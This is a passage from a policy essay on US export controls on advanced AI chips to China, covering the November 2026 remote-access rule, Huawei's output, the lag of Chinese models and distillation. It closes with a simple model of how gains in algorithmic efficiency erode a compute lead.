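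Estimates of how much of China's AI compute is rented vary. The Institute for Progress put the share at 24 percent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at about a fifth, after ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April. Their estimates of the amount rented are closer. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip), and 24 percent of the Institute's national total of 4.6 million is 1.1 million. They disagree about how many chips are inside China. ChinaTalk also calculates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

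On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions, and it took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, a very small cluster by current standards.

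The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Data centers with Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license or drop those customers. Exporters need licenses for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Chipmakers such as TSMC have fewer ways to clear an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

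Companies reacted within days. Damac, a Dubai data center operator, gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China." But BIS had not yet decided on any licenses, and the rule gives it wide discretion. Data centers need no license for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. The largest operator in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, a company with a video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops advanced AI models. Chinese companies can also still rent chips in data centers inside the United States.

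ChinaTalk modeled the rule's effect as a delay in when Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute. For each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month, so the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of it. The rule's legal basis may also be weak. BIS now holds that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had urged Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it had any.

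In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group considers strict enforcement and a return to bargaining with China, but thinks a middle path is more likely than either. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

### What Huawei can make

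Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. The same article found that developers trained over 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

The gap in 2026 was still very large. The Hudson Institute, which advocates strict controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the United States' 6.89 million. Epoch AI, a research group less involved in the policy dispute, puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of the compute Nvidia ships worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has an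 estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory Huawei's main obstacle. The shortage matters to Nvidia's argument because, although denying China American chips gives Huawei more customers, Huawei cannot supply them without memory and better lithography machines, which are also under export controls. Allowing sales of the H200 did not win the market back, since Beijing kept most of the chips out. The researcher Kyle Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". That effort began well before 2022, and a few licensed sales are unlikely to end it.

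The controls have probably still made China's effort to produce its own chips more urgent. Huawei has brought forward the release of an AI training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress expects chips not designed in the United States to provide about 35 percent of China's compute at the end of 2027, or about 3 million of a forecast total of 8.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is a small fraction of those 3 million, so the forecast must include a steep rise in 2027 or many chips from earlier years and other Chinese makers.

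### The lag of Chinese models

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models in late 2026 did about as well as American models had done six and a half months earlier, which is the usual figure for the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites two similar estimates. An Epoch AI comparison of two recent models found a gap of six to seven months, and in September Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

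These gaps are all between released models, so they exclude any models that companies keep for their own use. They are also a poor guide to how widely a country can use AI, because serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute even if training it took little.

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been with free trade in chips. They might have matched American developers or overtaken them, so the short lag alone does not show that the controls have failed. The first signs from the November rule suggest that compute matters to Chinese developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

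Distillation explains part of the closeness. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats this as one of the main ways Chinese companies make up for their lack of chips. Several of the companies deny it. Chinese companies have also had to use their chips carefully. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). According to BOFIT, Chinese developers have sped up their models by accepting lower accuracy in some calculations.

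### Chips and the four tests

Advanced chips do well on two tests of a chokepoint, whether developers need them and whether they come from few sources. No developer has built a leading model without thousands of them, and although distillation reduces the number required, developers still need some. The supply is more concentrated than that of uranium in 1939, which came from four rich deposits and many poor ones. A single company makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce chips.

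Whether China can replace foreign chips in time depends on how long it has. The wartime programs had a deadline because the war was going to end. AI has no such date, although people who expect a decisive advance within a few years think there is effectively one. Huawei looks unable to replace the chips China gets from abroad within two or three years, but it would be rash to assume that it will still be unable to in ten, given how badly General Groves misjudged what a determined government could do with poor ore.

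Control is the weakest part of the chip chokepoint. The United States can stop a new lithography machine or a legal shipment of chips, but the Institute for Progress estimates that 46 percent of China's compute came from chips that had evaded the restrictions or were legally outside them. The United States also does not hold the sources of chips as it held the uranium ore on Staten Island. TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast, where China could destroy or blockade them. China also has its own chokepoint, because it controls many of the raw materials that chip makers need.

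### Where the comparison breaks down

Uranium ore is consumed in processing, but a chip keeps working for years, so it is more like the separation equipment at Oak Ridge than the ore. This is why people can rent chips. Oak Ridge could in principle have enriched uranium for a foreign customer, but somebody would have had to carry the product across a border. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can send anywhere and a thief can copy without taking the original.

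Being able to count chips also helps less than it should. Officials know how many chips Nvidia sells, just as the army knew how many drums of ore stood on Staten Island, but in the Megaspeed audit Nvidia at first lost track of more than a third of one customer's chips. Chips are also more profitable to smuggle, since a truckload of servers is worth millions of dollars, while the Congo ore was worth so little that smuggling it by the ton would hardly have paid.

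Unlike uranium, chips age quickly. The oxide that France hid in a Moroccan mine in 1940 had not deteriorated when it went into a reactor eight years later. The Institute for Progress found that developers have kept using older generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. A stockpile of chips is therefore a poor defense against an embargo, and controls on new chips should start to hurt within a few years even if they don't affect old ones. The same rate of aging makes Trump's idea of selling Blackwell chips in two or three years riskier than it sounds, because the chips might still be useful for training.

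During the war, the American government could tell potters and glassmakers to stop using uranium. It can't do the same with chips, which have so many ordinary uses that any broad rule disrupts legitimate trade. ChinaTalk reports, citing the Financial Times, that after the November rule TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to Chinese phone makers as well as AI companies. The exemption for recommender systems is an attempt to spare civilian business, but a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model.

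### How falling compute needs erode a lead

Waiting helps a country that is short of advanced chips, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less compute. A country with only a tenth of the uranium it needed for a plutonium bomb could not have got the bomb by waiting, since better chemistry would not have reduced the amount needed by much.

Suppose a leading program needs an amount of compute C to reach some capability for the first time, and better methods divide the requirement by *a* every year. After *t* years the requirement is C/*a*ᵗ. A second program that has only a tenth of C can match the capability when *a*ᵗ equals 10, which gives

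t = log 10 / log a

The second program arrives 2.1 years after the first if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1.3 years after if it improves sixfold. The table also covers a 16-fold gap, with the second program's compute either fixed or growing 1.9-fold a year, the rate the Institute for Progress forecasts for China's total compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | One-tenth of the compute, fixed | One-sixteenth, fixed | One-sixteenth, growing 1.9-fold a year |
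|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The calculation assumes that the second program learns of every improvement immediately and that the improvements work as well for it as for a program with more compute. Neither assumption is quite true. American companies now publish much less about their methods, and some methods may help only in very large models.

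The rates are also uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Under their 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months, a program with a tenth of the compute would be delayed by 1.4 to 3.9 years. Later estimates of the yearly reduction, based on many different tests, tend to be higher, and sixfold is a reasonable fast case.

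By the time the second program reaches the leader's earlier capability, the same improvements have made the leader's compute ten times as productive. If both keep the same relative amounts of compute, the second program stays 2.1 or 1.3 years behind indefinitely, and it falls further behind if the leader buys chips faster. The value of the controls therefore depends on the goal, because they can preserve a lead for as long as the gap in compute lasts but can only delay a rival from reaching any particular dangerous capability.

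The real lag is about half a year, much shorter than any delay in the table. With a fixed 16-fold gap, efficiency would have to improve more than 160-fold a year to produce a lag that short, which is far outside the published range. Distillation probably accounts for much of the difference. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the Institute for Progress put the American lead at about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation recovers roughly half of it. This account is secondhand, although 13 months happens to match the table's fastest case. The national ratio may also exaggerate the gap that matters, because American compute is split among several competing developers, who spend much of it on serving customers.
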